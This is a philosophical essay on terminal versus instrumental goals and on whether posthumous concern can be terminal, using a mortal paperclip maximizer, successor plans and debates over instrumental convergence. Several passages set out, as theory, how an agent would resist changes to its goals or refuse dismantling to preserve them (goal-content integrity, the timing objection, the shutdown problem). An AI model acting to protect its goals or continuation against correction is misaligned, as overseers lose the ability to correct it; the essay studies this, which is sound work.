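# Terminal and instrumental goals, and whether one can care about the world after one's death for its own sake

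## The two kinds of goal, and a dispute about the world after one's death

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it expects that thing to lead to something else it wants. An agent is a person, animal or machine that acts to get what it wants. Philosophers have made this distinction between goals since antiquity, usually in terms of ends and means, and people who think about artificial intelligence use it too.

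Everyday goals are mostly easy to classify as terminal or instrumental. Someone who books a dentist's appointment wants healthy teeth, and would skip the drilling if their teeth didn't need it. Posthumous concern is harder to classify. The term covers any wish about how the world should go after one's own death, such as the wish behind a will, or the hope that people not yet born will live in peace. Some philosophers have argued that such a wish is never terminal and always serves a goal concerning the person's own life, because nothing can matter to a person who no longer exists.

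### The dispute

A poster on an internet forum described a conversation they had had more than once. They would say that they wanted to live forever but that, if they couldn't, they would still like some kind of thinking being to carry on. The other person would ask why they should care, since they would be dead by then. The poster had tried answering that they care now, while alive, about which future comes to pass. This answer never worked, and they wanted a better way to put it.

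One commenter asked whether the objector also thought it was stupid to write a will or have children. Another offered to play the objector's part and named the character Bob. Bob doesn't intend to have children and thinks people who want them are mistaken, though he grants that a will is a sensible tool for anyone who has committed to having them. He wants to maximize his own utility. He knows that some actions give him a warm feeling and that his brain is full of biases.

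The argument then turned to whether concern for the world after one's death is a terminal or an instrumental goal. One participant, the defender, attributed the difference with Bob to a choice of terminal goals, and thought that once those were fixed there was nothing left to discuss. Another, the doubter, found it odd that anyone would have the world after their death as a terminal goal, and suspected that the concern served some other goal. The doubter compared it to a paperclip maximizer's concern for nickel. A paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent whose only terminal goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It would go to great lengths to secure nickel, but only as a means to more paperclips.

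The defender objected that this got causation backwards, since no one could care about events after their death only as a means to affect events before it. The doubter returned to the paperclip maximizer and supposed it was mortal. It would certainly care what happened after its death, the doubter argued, because it would want the number of paperclips to keep rising, and it would plan for that while making as many as it could in its lifetime. The doubter meant this as an example of caring instrumentally. The defender replied, "But that's quite directly caring about what happens after you die."

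The two agree about what the mortal maximizer would do, including what it would plan for the years after its death. They disagree about whether its interest in those years is like its interest in nickel or its interest in paperclips. Each thinks the example obviously favours their own side, which suggests that they are using at least one word in two different senses.

### A model with four parts

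In his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky carefully defines the two terms they were using. He starts from a defect in English, which uses the same verb for different kinds of want. Someone whose sister is ill can say both that they want her to live and that they want to give her penicillin.

He first tries defining instrumental values as desirable strictly on condition of their expected consequences, and terminal values as desirable without any such condition. He then gives a counterexample. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while and not give her the penicillin. The value of her life therefore seems conditional on consequences too, but it would be absurd to conclude that he wanted her to live only because he expected the Earth to survive.

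Yudkowsky's way out is to stop arguing about English and write down a very small decision-maker. It has four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, don't give it;
- a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a set of conditional probabilities, which say how likely each outcome is given each action: with penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living and a 0.1 chance of dying, and without it 0.3 and 0.7.

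To choose, the agent works out the expected utility of each action. It multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of [ utility(outcome) × probability(outcome given action) ]

EU(give penicillin) = (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9

EU(don't give it) = (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3

It takes the action with the higher figure, so it gives the penicillin.

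Yudkowsky imagines coming to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. Suppose the two probabilities swap, so that the sister has a 0.3 chance of surviving with the drug and a 0.9 chance without it. The expected utilities swap too, and an agent that was trying to give her penicillin will now try to keep it from her. The utilities are still 1 and 0, because the agent's terminal goal doesn't depend on what it believes about penicillin. Only its instrumental goal, which does depend on that belief, has changed.

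This model also solves the black hole problem. An outcome in the model is a whole course of events, so "she recovers and the Earth goes on" and "she recovers and a black hole swallows the Earth" are different outcomes, each with its own number. Her recovery can count in favour of both, while the loss of the Earth counts far more heavily against the second. A goal is terminal if the utility function counts the thing itself, so it can remain terminal even when another terminal goal outweighs it.

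Yudkowsky points out that instrumental values have disappeared from this model. Penicillin has no number of its own, because actions lead straight to outcomes with nothing in between. Instrumental values return once the model represents the steps by which events cause other events. Suppose some state B reliably leads to C, however B came about. An agent that wants C can then save work by first finding a B that leads to C, then an action that leads to B. On this account, an instrumental value is just a shortcut in planning, and a sensible planner drops it when the regularity fails. A person who wants chocolate wants to drive to the shop, and so wants to get into the car, but won't tear the door off to do it. If the person hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, they no longer want to drive there.

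Yudkowsky admits that real people don't separate the two kinds of goal as neatly as the model does. "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" don't feel like different kinds of belief to the person who holds them. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that less crime is itself a means to people's lives and happiness. The model is best read as a definition of the distinction, not as a description of how a human brain stores its goals.

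Still, it shows why the forum participants had a real disagreement. If two people both want less crime but disagree about whether a ban would reduce it, evidence could settle their dispute. If they disagree about terminal goals, facts about consequences may not change either person's mind. The defender claimed that concern for the world after one's death is a terminal goal, and put this in nearly the terms of the model, saying that a utility function for them would depend on their projections of what happens after they die. They added that it was not their *goal* to have such a utility function. This is a fair point, because a person can want there to be peace in the next century without also wanting to be the sort of person who wants it, just as the agent with the penicillin wants its sister to live and has no view about its own wants.

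### Two distinctions in goodness

Philosophers more often speak of "final" or "intrinsic" value than of terminal goals, and many writers treat these terms as equivalent. *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a wiki entry for the effective altruism community, for example, gives "terminal value" as another name for intrinsic value and contrasts it with instrumental value. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard, a moral philosopher at Harvard, objects that this division treats two separate questions as one.

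A thing has final value if we value it as an end, and instrumental value if we value it as a means. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value concerns where a thing's goodness comes from. A thing has intrinsic value if it is good in virtue of its own internal properties, and extrinsic value if its goodness comes from some other source. "Intrinsic" and "instrumental" are therefore not opposites, since they belong to different distinctions.

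The distinction matters because the answers seem not always to match. Korsgaard's example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake because of the part it plays in our lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised June 2025) gives Shelly Kagan's case of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. An identical pen would have the same internal properties but not the same history. If Lincoln's pen is worth keeping for its own sake, it has final value without intrinsic value. Eric Brown gives a much older example in the comments on Pakaluk's *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007). On his reading, the Stoics held that health is valuable as an end although its value depends on other things.

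Merging the two distinctions leads to mistaken inferences. Korsgaard's example is things that are good because they are pleasant. If a walk by the sea is good because the walker enjoys it, its goodness has a source outside the walk. Anyone who equates "extrinsic" with "instrumental" must then conclude that the walk is merely a means to pleasure, which doesn't follow. It is easy to make a similar mistake about posthumous concern. Suppose a woman hopes that her great-grandchildren will flourish, and would care much less if they were somebody else's. Her hope depends on their relation to her, but this alone doesn't show that she wants their flourishing as a means to something for herself. The relation may explain why she has the goal without the goal serving a further one.

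Korsgaard's scheme needs some repair, though. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), the philosopher Rae Langton imagines a man called Rudolph who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects, so the ring is neither an "end" nor a "means". Langton proposes that valuing a thing instrumentally should mean valuing it for its effects, which is one of several ways of valuing it for the sake of something else. So an instrumental goal, as defined at the head of the section, is one that an agent holds for what it will *bring about*, and a wish is not instrumental merely because it is connected with something else.

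Korsgaard herself remarks that we value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes, on condition that they are useful. If that is coherent, a thing can have final value partly *because* it is a means. A cook, for example, can want a good knife both for cooking and for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious possibility, and it is a reason to keep the word "only" in the definition of an instrumental goal.

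### What an agent values, and what is valuable

Langton's second repair bears more directly on the subject. As Korsgaard first states them, the contrast between ends and means is about how we value things, while the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic is about how things have value. Langton thinks both contrasts apply both to how we value things and to how things have value. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do or valued it as a means to anything. Conversely, a miser values money for its own sake, although it has only instrumental value. A child may value a tattered teddy bear for its own sake even if the bear has no value at all.

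The miser and the child show that what an agent wants for its own sake is a separate question from what is worth wanting for its own sake. The distinction between terminal and instrumental goals concerns what the agent wants. So does the question of whether someone can care about the world after their death for its own sake, and the answer could be yes even if such caring were as foolish as the miser's.

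This leaves aside some large philosophical claims. In the book manuscript *Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good must be good *for someone*. If she is right, a universe full of paperclips, with no one to benefit from them, is not good, but an agent could still want it. Her thesis limits what can be good, and it would take a further argument to show that it also limits what an agent can have as a goal.

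The difference between ends and means doesn't depend on emotions, so it applies to the model's agent even if "wanting", as the model defines it, is too thin to count as caring. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2024) says that valuing a thing normally involves a belief, a susceptibility to various emotions about the thing, a disposition to feel that those emotions are merited, and a disposition to treat certain considerations about the thing as reasons for action. An agent made of four lists has none of the emotions, and perhaps only creatures something like us can value anything in Scheffler's sense. But someone who grieves over a burnt library may have loved the books or may have needed them for a thesis, and we can just as sensibly ask whether an agent that can't grieve wanted the books for their own sake or for some further purpose.

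### The paperclip maximizer

An imagined agent without human feelings is useful here for that reason. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives several examples of how much an artificial mind's motives could differ from ours, including the paperclip maximizer and a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He states the paperclip maximizer's goal as "to maximize the total number of paperclips in its future lightcone". The future lightcone is the region of space and time that the agent could still affect, given that no influence travels faster than light.

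Bostrom claims that such agents could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal ("final" is his word for terminal). He calls this the orthogonality thesis and allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which does not determine what ends an agent has.

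He leaves open whether some goals are irrational in a stronger sense. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and he would plan to have his worst pains on Tuesdays. Similarly, even if it is senseless for an agent to work for paperclips it will never see, the agent may still have that goal.

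## State what is wanted and over what period: the paperclip maximizer and its successor

The two forum participants argued about whether concern for the world after one's death is a terminal goal, but they never agreed on what a person with that concern wants. A retired builder might say she cares about what happens after she dies. She may want a result that happens to come after her death, such as clean water in her town, no matter who provides it. She may want to have a lasting effect herself, in which case a water system somebody else built wouldn't satisfy her. She may want particular people, such as her children, to do well. Or she may really just want to live longer.

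An agent can have several wishes with different objects, and one could be terminal while another is instrumental. So before asking which kind a goal is, it helps to write down what the agent wants and the scope of the goal, meaning the times, places and beings it covers. "As many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether a rival's clips count, or clips from the next century. In Bostrom's version, which refers to the future lightcone, every clip in the region the agent could still affect counts, whoever makes it, including at times after the agent has stopped running.

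### Ten years and four plans

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has ten years left before it shuts down for good, and can make 100 clips a year by itself. It has four plans to choose from:

- **Plan A:** It works alone to the end and makes 1,000 clips.
- **Plan B:** It gives up four years of production to build a successor, an agent that will carry on after it. It makes 600 clips in its other six years, and the successor makes 5,000 after the first agent has gone.
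- **Plan C:** This is Plan B with a less reliable successor. The successor will certainly run and thrive, but it keeps the goal of making clips only with probability *p*. If it loses the goal, it makes none.
- **Plan D:** It spends the four years equipping a stranger's factory. It makes 600 clips itself, and the factory makes 6,000 after it has gone.

Neither the successor nor the factory makes anything while the first agent is still running. The table shows how the plans score on four goals the agent might have. Plan C's entry in the top row is an expected number of clips.

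| Goal | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips ever | 1,000 | 5,600 | 600 + 5,000*p* | 6,600 |
| Clips made before I end | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Clips made by me | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| That my successor exists and thrives | no | yes | yes | no |

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter when they are made, chooses D. An agent that wants clips made before it ends chooses A, and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The second agent doesn't choose A out of impatience, since it would wait nine years for a machine that made 2,000 clips in the tenth.

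"Clips made before I end" and "clips made by me" get the same scores here, but they are different goals and can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent could spend one year repairing a neighbour's machine, which would then make 50 clips a year for the remaining nine years. There would be 1,350 clips by the time the agent ended, 900 made by the agent and 450 by the neighbour's machine. An agent that wants clips made before it ends would do the repair, but one that wants to make clips itself would refuse, because it would make 100 fewer.

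"By me" also needs to be defined. In the table, it means clips made by the agent's own machinery. If the agent counted every clip it helped to cause, the stranger's 6,000 would count too, and it would choose D. People who want to leave a legacy often mean something in between. The founder of a firm may count what the firm does after her death, but not what a competitor does with money she once lent it. An agent with that sort of goal would choose B.

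The choice between B and D tests how the agent regards its successor. Both plans take four years and leave the same 600 clips from the agent's lifetime. D then gives 1,000 more clips, while B gives a successor. If the agent values the successor only as a way of getting clips, it will choose the stranger's factory instead. If the agent wants the successor to exist and thrive for the successor's own sake, it still has a reason to choose B, even knowing that the factory would make more clips. This is an instance of the substitution test, which offers the agent another way to reach the supposed further end.

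One choice isn't enough to show what the agent wants. An agent that wanted both clips and its successor would still choose D if it valued the successor at less than 1,000 clips. Reducing the number of extra clips from the factory would test for this. An agent that still chose D for one extra clip would have hardly any terminal concern for its successor. A choice of B is ambiguous too, because the agent may want to have a lasting effect of its own, or may just distrust the stranger. If it thinks the factory has only an 80% chance of opening, it expects 4,800 later clips from D and 5,000 from B, so B is better even if it cares only about clips.

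None of the plans satisfies a wish not to end, since the agent stops after ten years in all of them. An agent that wants as many clips as possible over all time does have a reason to keep running. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future can often do more for that goal if it is still around to act. But this reason is instrumental, and it disappears when ending would serve the goal better. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a robot that fetches coffee. The robot avoids being flattened by a truck because the coffee would then not arrive, but it might sacrifice itself more readily than a person would if that were the best way to deliver the coffee. Under Plan B, the maximizer would likewise let its successor dismantle it three years early if its parts would raise the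 successor's output by more than the 300 clips the maximizer would have made in that time. An agent with a terminal goal of not ending would want to refuse to be dismantled.

### Parts and means

If the maximizer's goal is to raise the number of clips ever made, the forum exchange becomes much easier to settle. The successor's 5,000 clips count toward that total, just as the maximizer's own 600 do. The successor itself doesn't count, and the maximizer wants it only as a means, as it wants nickel. "What happens after you die" covers both the successor's clips and whether the successor has electricity. So the defender was right that the maximizer cares directly about some things that happen after its death, such as the clips, and the doubter was right that it cares about others only instrumentally, such as the electricity.

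The maximizer doesn't value the time after its death as such, either as an end or as a means. Suppose engineers discover that it will last twelve years instead of ten, but that this will make no difference to how many clips there are or when. The clips of years eleven and twelve will no longer be posthumous, but the maximizer has no reason to be pleased or sorry about that. The doubter's puzzlement would be fair if people cared about the time after their deaths *because* they would be dead. But someone who hopes for peace in the next century may want peace in every century, including the ones she won't see.

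G. E. Moore distinguished parts from means in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He noted that both can be called necessary conditions for a good thing, since it can't exist unless they do, but only the parts belong to the good thing itself. Moore adds that a means is necessary only because of the way causes happen to work. The same good could exist without it under other laws of nature, whereas a whole can't even conceivably exist without its parts.

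No particular clip is necessary either, since the total stays the same if the successor spoils one clip and makes another. But only another clip can replace a clip in the total, whereas anything that leads to clips can replace the successor.

Nickel is not part of the maximizer's end, even though it can end up inside a clip. The maximizer wants as many clips as possible, so a brass clip counts as much as a nickel one, and a warehouse full of nickel adds nothing to the total. Whether something is part of an end depends on what the agent wants, not on what a paperclip is made of.

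The total number of clips is a simple whole, and each clip adds one to it. Moore was more interested in wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. He suggests that a living arm might have no intrinsic value apart from the body, although the body has great value partly because the arm is there. Many human projects are like this. A mason working on a cathedral that will take a century may want the finished building and think a vault worthless without it. The vault is still part of what he wants, even if other people will close it after his death, and the scaffolding is a means to it. He couldn't discover this difference by asking what each is worth on its own, since he would answer "nothing" for both.

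The same distinction helps with an old puzzle in Aristotle, who says that people choose things like pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". This looks inconsistent if "for the sake of" always means "as a means to". W. F. R. Hardie's *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965) argues that Aristotle confused an inclusive end, which takes in the various things a person wants when they reflect on their desires and plan their life, with a dominant end, a single supreme object of desire. Ackrill's *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974) defends the inclusive reading. If eudaimonia includes everything worth having for its own sake, then someone who acts well for its own sake is also acting for the sake of eudaimonia, because acting well is part of it. Ackrill compares this to a golfer, who putts for the sake of playing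 golf because putting is part of the game, not a means to it like buying a putter.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant this. Some think his eudaimonia consists of contemplation alone and that the other virtues merely promote it. The distinction is sound either way, and it answers one form of the doubter's suspicion that posthumous concern serves some other goal. Suppose a woman says that she wants her town to have clean water in a hundred years for the sake of a better future. The better future is a further goal, but the clean water is part of it, so she hasn't shown that she wants the water only instrumentally.

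### Why the maximizer wants its successor to want clips

Under Plan C the successor may lose the goal. On "clips ever", Plan C beats working alone when

600 + 5,000*p* > 1,000, which means *p* > 400/5,000 = 0.08.

So if the only alternative is Plan A, the maximizer should build the successor even if there is a nine in ten chance that it won't care about clips. The maximizer gives up 400 clips over the four years for a possible gain of 5,000. But it has a strong reason to raise *p*. Spending one more year checking the successor's goal would mean making 100 fewer clips, and would be worth doing if it raised *p* by more than 0.02.

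An agent whose goal is for its successor to thrive has no such reason. The successor thrives under Plan C whether or not it keeps making clips, so Plans B and C are equally good for this agent. A father who wants his daughter to be happy, and doesn't mind whether she takes over his bakery, is in roughly the same position. A father who mainly wants the bakery to go on will worry about whether his daughter likes baking, and may leave it to somebody else.

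Bostrom gives the same sort of argument about an agent's own future self. An agent is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. The argument applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant.

Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), imagines someone proposing that a paperclip maximizer take up ecosystem preservation instead. The maximizer judges the proposal by whether keeping its goal or switching would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the example of a maximizer considering thumbtacks to answer the natural objection that this test is rigged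 in favour of paperclips. The maximizer needs some criterion for which goal is better, and while it is deciding, its goal is still paperclips.

Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping the same goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Such an agent can copy itself or move to another machine, so the survival of a particular machine may matter little. He suggests that in a population of such agents, it might sometimes make more sense to identify individuals by their final values than by their bodies or memories. So for a maximizer that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, a successor with the same goal is about as good as a longer life, and better if the successor makes clips faster.

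Even so, the maximizer wants its successor to share its goal only as a means to more clips, and it would give up that shared goal for enough clips. Häggström imagines a more intelligent being that can read the maximizer's source code and orders it to change its goal to ecosystem preservation. Suppose a being like that offers to make 10,000 clips itself if our maximizer's successor cares about ecosystems and makes no clips. The total would be 10,600, more than any of the four plans gives, so the maximizer should build a successor that doesn't care about clips.

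Bostrom lists several such exceptions. An agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about what it wants. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also makes an exception for an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts.

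*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that when an agent has more than one terminal goal, self-preservation can promote one of them without promoting the whole set. The same is true of passing on a goal. The father with the bakery may want it to continue and also want his daughter to choose her own life. Bringing her up to love bread would serve the first goal, but pushing too hard would conflict with the second.

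The general tendency remains despite these exceptions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality favours if an agent's intrinsic desires are selected at random. He still found a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. However, a bias is weaker than a requirement, and whether instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their desires is disputed.

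### The timing objection

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Bostrom's argument is about means-rationality, which an agent violates when it fails to take a means required for a goal it has. What they call the timing problem is that an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

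The argument is related to what philosophers call the wide-scope interpretation of instrumental coherence. ("Scope" here means how much of a sentence a rational requirement covers, not the scope of a goal.) Someone who intends an end, believes that a certain means is necessary for it, and doesn't intend the means is incoherent. On the wide-scope view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains, this person can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. The encyclopedia reports the objection that these don't all seem equally rational. Still, if dropping the end is one way to comply with the requirement, it is hard to see how the requirement could forbid it.

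In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said he wasn't predicting that AI systems would abandon their goals. He claimed only that they wouldn't be making an instrumental mistake if they did. In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents her with it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. According to the paper, she hasn't failed at any of her goals, because by Tuesday eating the cake is no longer one of them.

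A critic in the same discussion replied by adapting another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and never finishes. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

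The paper anticipates this reply, which it calls the delay objection. It answers that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail at it while the agent still has it: "Such a failure necessarily occurs after the agent no longer has that goal". The critic responds that means-irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means, whenever the failure comes. This seems right. An archer who wants to hit the target and doesn't bother to aim is irrational before the arrow lands, even if a lucky gust of wind then carries it to the target.

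Other participants thought that the answer depended on what the goal covers. One compared two paperclip maximizers. A myopic one counts only the clips that its next action will produce, while a standard one counts all future clips. Suppose two actions each produce ten clips, but one of them also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. The myopic maximizer is indifferent between them. The standard maximizer avoids the change, because an agent that wants cakes will make fewer clips later. A participant who wrote this out in symbols distinguished two things an agent might maximize:

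- the expected sum, over all times *t*, of V_now(s_t)
- the expected sum, over all times *t*, of V_t(s_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time *t*, V_now is the agent's present utility function, and V_t is the one it will have at time *t*. An agent that maximizes the sum of V_now(s_t) over time judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to keep that goal. An agent that maximizes the sum of V_t(s_t) should switch at once to a goal that is easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be air.

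Southan didn't accept that his argument was about agents of the second sort. He said his point was that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, whether or not it satisfies anything. He also thought it irrelevant whether an agent was myopic, and suspected that the real disagreement was over what it is to have a goal.

He seems to be right about some wishes. A woman who wants to go swimming tomorrow, if she still feels like it, loses nothing if the feeling passes overnight, so she has no reason to keep it alive. If Ronya's wish for cake is like that, she makes no mistake on Monday. But Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on wanting it. Her goal covers times when she may no longer hold it, and so does "clips ever". Bostrom's argument therefore works only for final goals that count results at times when the agent might no longer have the goal, which is a large class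 but doesn't include every goal an agent could have.

The timing objection is also much weaker against the argument about successors. A maximizer that builds an unreliable successor goes on wanting clips until it shuts down. If it chose Plan C with *p* at 0.05, it would still want clips when it accepted an expected 850 instead of the 1,000 it could have had.

Southan, Ward and Semler limit their claim to cases in which the means is the goal itself, so they needn't deny this. But their reason seems to apply more widely than they intend. Suppose a man knows that his will is invalid but doesn't get round to signing the corrected copy. His plan for his estate fails only after his death, when he no longer has any goals. If the timing of the failure excuses Marian, it should excuse him too, and nobody could ever be instrumentally irrational about what happens after their death. They could answer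 that the man loses his goal by dying, whereas Marian lets hers go. That difference is real, but it isn't one of timing, since both failures come after the goal has gone. The simpler explanation of the man's mistake is that, on the day he leaves the copy unsigned, he wants his estate to go to certain people after he dies.

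## Ask what each goal is for, and follow the order of causes

Once a person has written down what she wants and over what period, she can ask what she wants each item for, and keep asking until the answer is "nothing further". Suppose the retired builder has left money in her will for a water system. She wants a local fund to get the money so that it can buy pipes, the pipes so that the town will have clean water, and the water so that children there won't fall ill. If someone asks what she wants *that* for, she may be puzzled and say she just wants them to be well. If so, the children's health is a terminal goal of hers, and the money, the pipes and the water are instrumental.

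"What for?" is a better question than "why?" because "why?" invites other kinds of answer. The builder might say she wants the children to be well because her brother died of typhoid. That explains how she came to care, but it isn't something she expects their health to bring about. Or she might say that illness is miserable, which only describes what she wants to prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction about value. Someone who thinks certain experiences are good because they are pleasant has named the feature that makes them good, not a further good that they serve. The encyclopedia also notes that a person could stop answering such questions out of weariness, so "nothing further" is an honest answer only if there is no further end.

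### Whether the answers must come to an end

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle gives the classic argument that we must want some things for their own sake. People make bridles for riding, he observes, and in war they ride to serve the general's strategy. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the series would never end and our desire would be "empty and vain". He takes this to bear on whether there is a chief good, an end that we want for its own sake and for which we want everything else.

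Several philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, have accused Aristotle of a fallacy here. Even if every chain ends somewhere, they needn't all end in the same place. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* mentions the usual comparison to someone who learns that all roads end somewhere and infers that there is one place where they all end. The builder might want the children's health, her neighbour's company and a game of chess on Sundays, each for its own sake.

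Aristotle may not have made this mistake. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, reads him as combining two separate premises: that there is some end, X, for the sake of which we want everything else, and that there is some end we don't want for the sake of anything else. Since we want every other end for the sake of X, only X can be the end in the second premise. This argument is valid, but it assumes that X exists. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) suggests instead that Aristotle was recommending that rational agents organize their lives around one final end. On this reading, "empty and vain" describes poor practical reasoning, not something impossible.

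We can classify someone's goals without finding a single end for everything she does, as long as each chain of means leads to something she wants for itself. Ruling out infinite chains doesn't guarantee this because, as Vranas points out, a chain can run in a circle. A man might want money to stay healthy, health to keep working, and work for the money. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, whom Vranas quotes, answer that someone in such a circle could get everything he desired and still get nothing he really wanted. Vranas replies that the man might also want one of the three for itself. This possibility matters to Vranas, who is looking for an end that serves nothing else, but it isn't a problem for classifying goals. If the man likes his work and would want it without the pay, his circle contains something he wants for itself.

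Infinite chains are harder to dismiss than Aristotle suggests. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, argues that Aristotle's claim about empty desire appears to be false as it stands, though plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. Some philosophers have also doubted that anything is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Dewey's view that an end in one context is a means in another, so there is no timeless list of ends, and Monroe Beardsley's view that all value is extrinsic. But a person's terminal goals this year needn't be on a timeless list. And Beardsley's view is about what has value, which is a separate question from what people want for its own sake, as the miser shows.

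*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a better reason to accept the weaker claim, using a simple model of a decision-maker. In that model, a state's instrumental value comes entirely from its links to outcomes that the utility function counts. If the function counts nothing in a chain of outcomes, the agent has no reason to take the first step, however long the chain is.

### Goals that someone wants for two reasons

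Aristotle says that we choose pleasure and virtue for the sake of happiness, but would still choose them if nothing resulted from them. Labelling such a goal "terminal" or "instrumental" would leave out one of these reasons, so it is better to record separately how much a person wants a thing for itself and what else she expects to get from it.

Suppose that, on the model's scale, a woman values a morning swim at 3 for its own sake and at 5 for the better health she expects from it, or 8 altogether. Having to get up early counts 4 against it, so she swims. If her doctor convinces her that the swim does nothing for her health, its value to her falls to 3, and she stops. An observer might wrongly conclude that she had only ever done it for her health.

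The record should also distinguish what something causes from what it is part of. Vranas repeats C. D. C. Reeve's example of someone who plays the cello both for its own sake and to contribute to a string quartet. Her playing is part of the quartet's performance, much as a putt is part of a round of golf. If she also plays to earn her rent, that belongs in a third entry, as a causal link.

### Why a posthumous event can't be a means to an earlier one

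The defender on the forum asked how anyone could care about events after their death only as a means of affecting events before it. The question suggests an argument:

1. Someone who wants an event only as a means wants it for something they expect it to cause.
2. Effects don't come before their causes, so anything that a posthumous event causes is posthumous too.
3. A chain of means ends in something the person wants for itself.

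It follows that anyone who wants a posthumous event wants some posthumous event for itself.

Suppose the fund in the builder's will lays the pipes two years after her death, the water starts to flow a year later, and the children's health improves over the following decade. Each step happens later than the one before, so the chain must end after her death. Although she may want the pipes only as a means, she can't want the whole series only as a means to something in her own life.

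The same is true of the mortal paperclip maximizer. It wants its successor to have electricity only for the sake of making clips. Electricity that reaches the successor after the maximizer has shut down can only help make clips after that point, so the maximizer wants those posthumous clips for their own sake.

Premise 3 is also easier to defend for particular events than for goals in general. Money, health and work can form a circle because they are general kinds of thing, and this month's wages pay for next month's food. Particular events can't form a circle of causes, since each would have to come before itself. An endless series is still possible. For example, a man might want each generation of his family to survive only so that it can produce the next. But if he wants none of them for itself, it is hard to say what he would lose if the line died out. More probably he wants the family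 to continue, and each generation is part of what he wants.

His case shows that the conclusion needs a small correction. A posthumous event may be part of something that began during the person's life. The mason, for example, may want the last vault of his cathedral only as part of the whole building. So the argument shows that anyone who wants a posthumous event wants some posthumous event either for itself or as part of something they want for itself.

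The second premise also needs a correction, because what people want depends on what they believe. A man who believed that prayers said after his death could have eased his father's last illness might want the prayers as a means to something in the past. The argument applies only to people who don't believe that later events can affect earlier ones.

The argument doesn't show that anyone has a want of this kind. Bob, the character who thinks it is a mistake to want children, can accept every step and still say he has no wishes about what happens after he dies. It also doesn't show that people want the event to happen after their death rather than before it, since the builder would be delighted if somebody laid the pipes next week.

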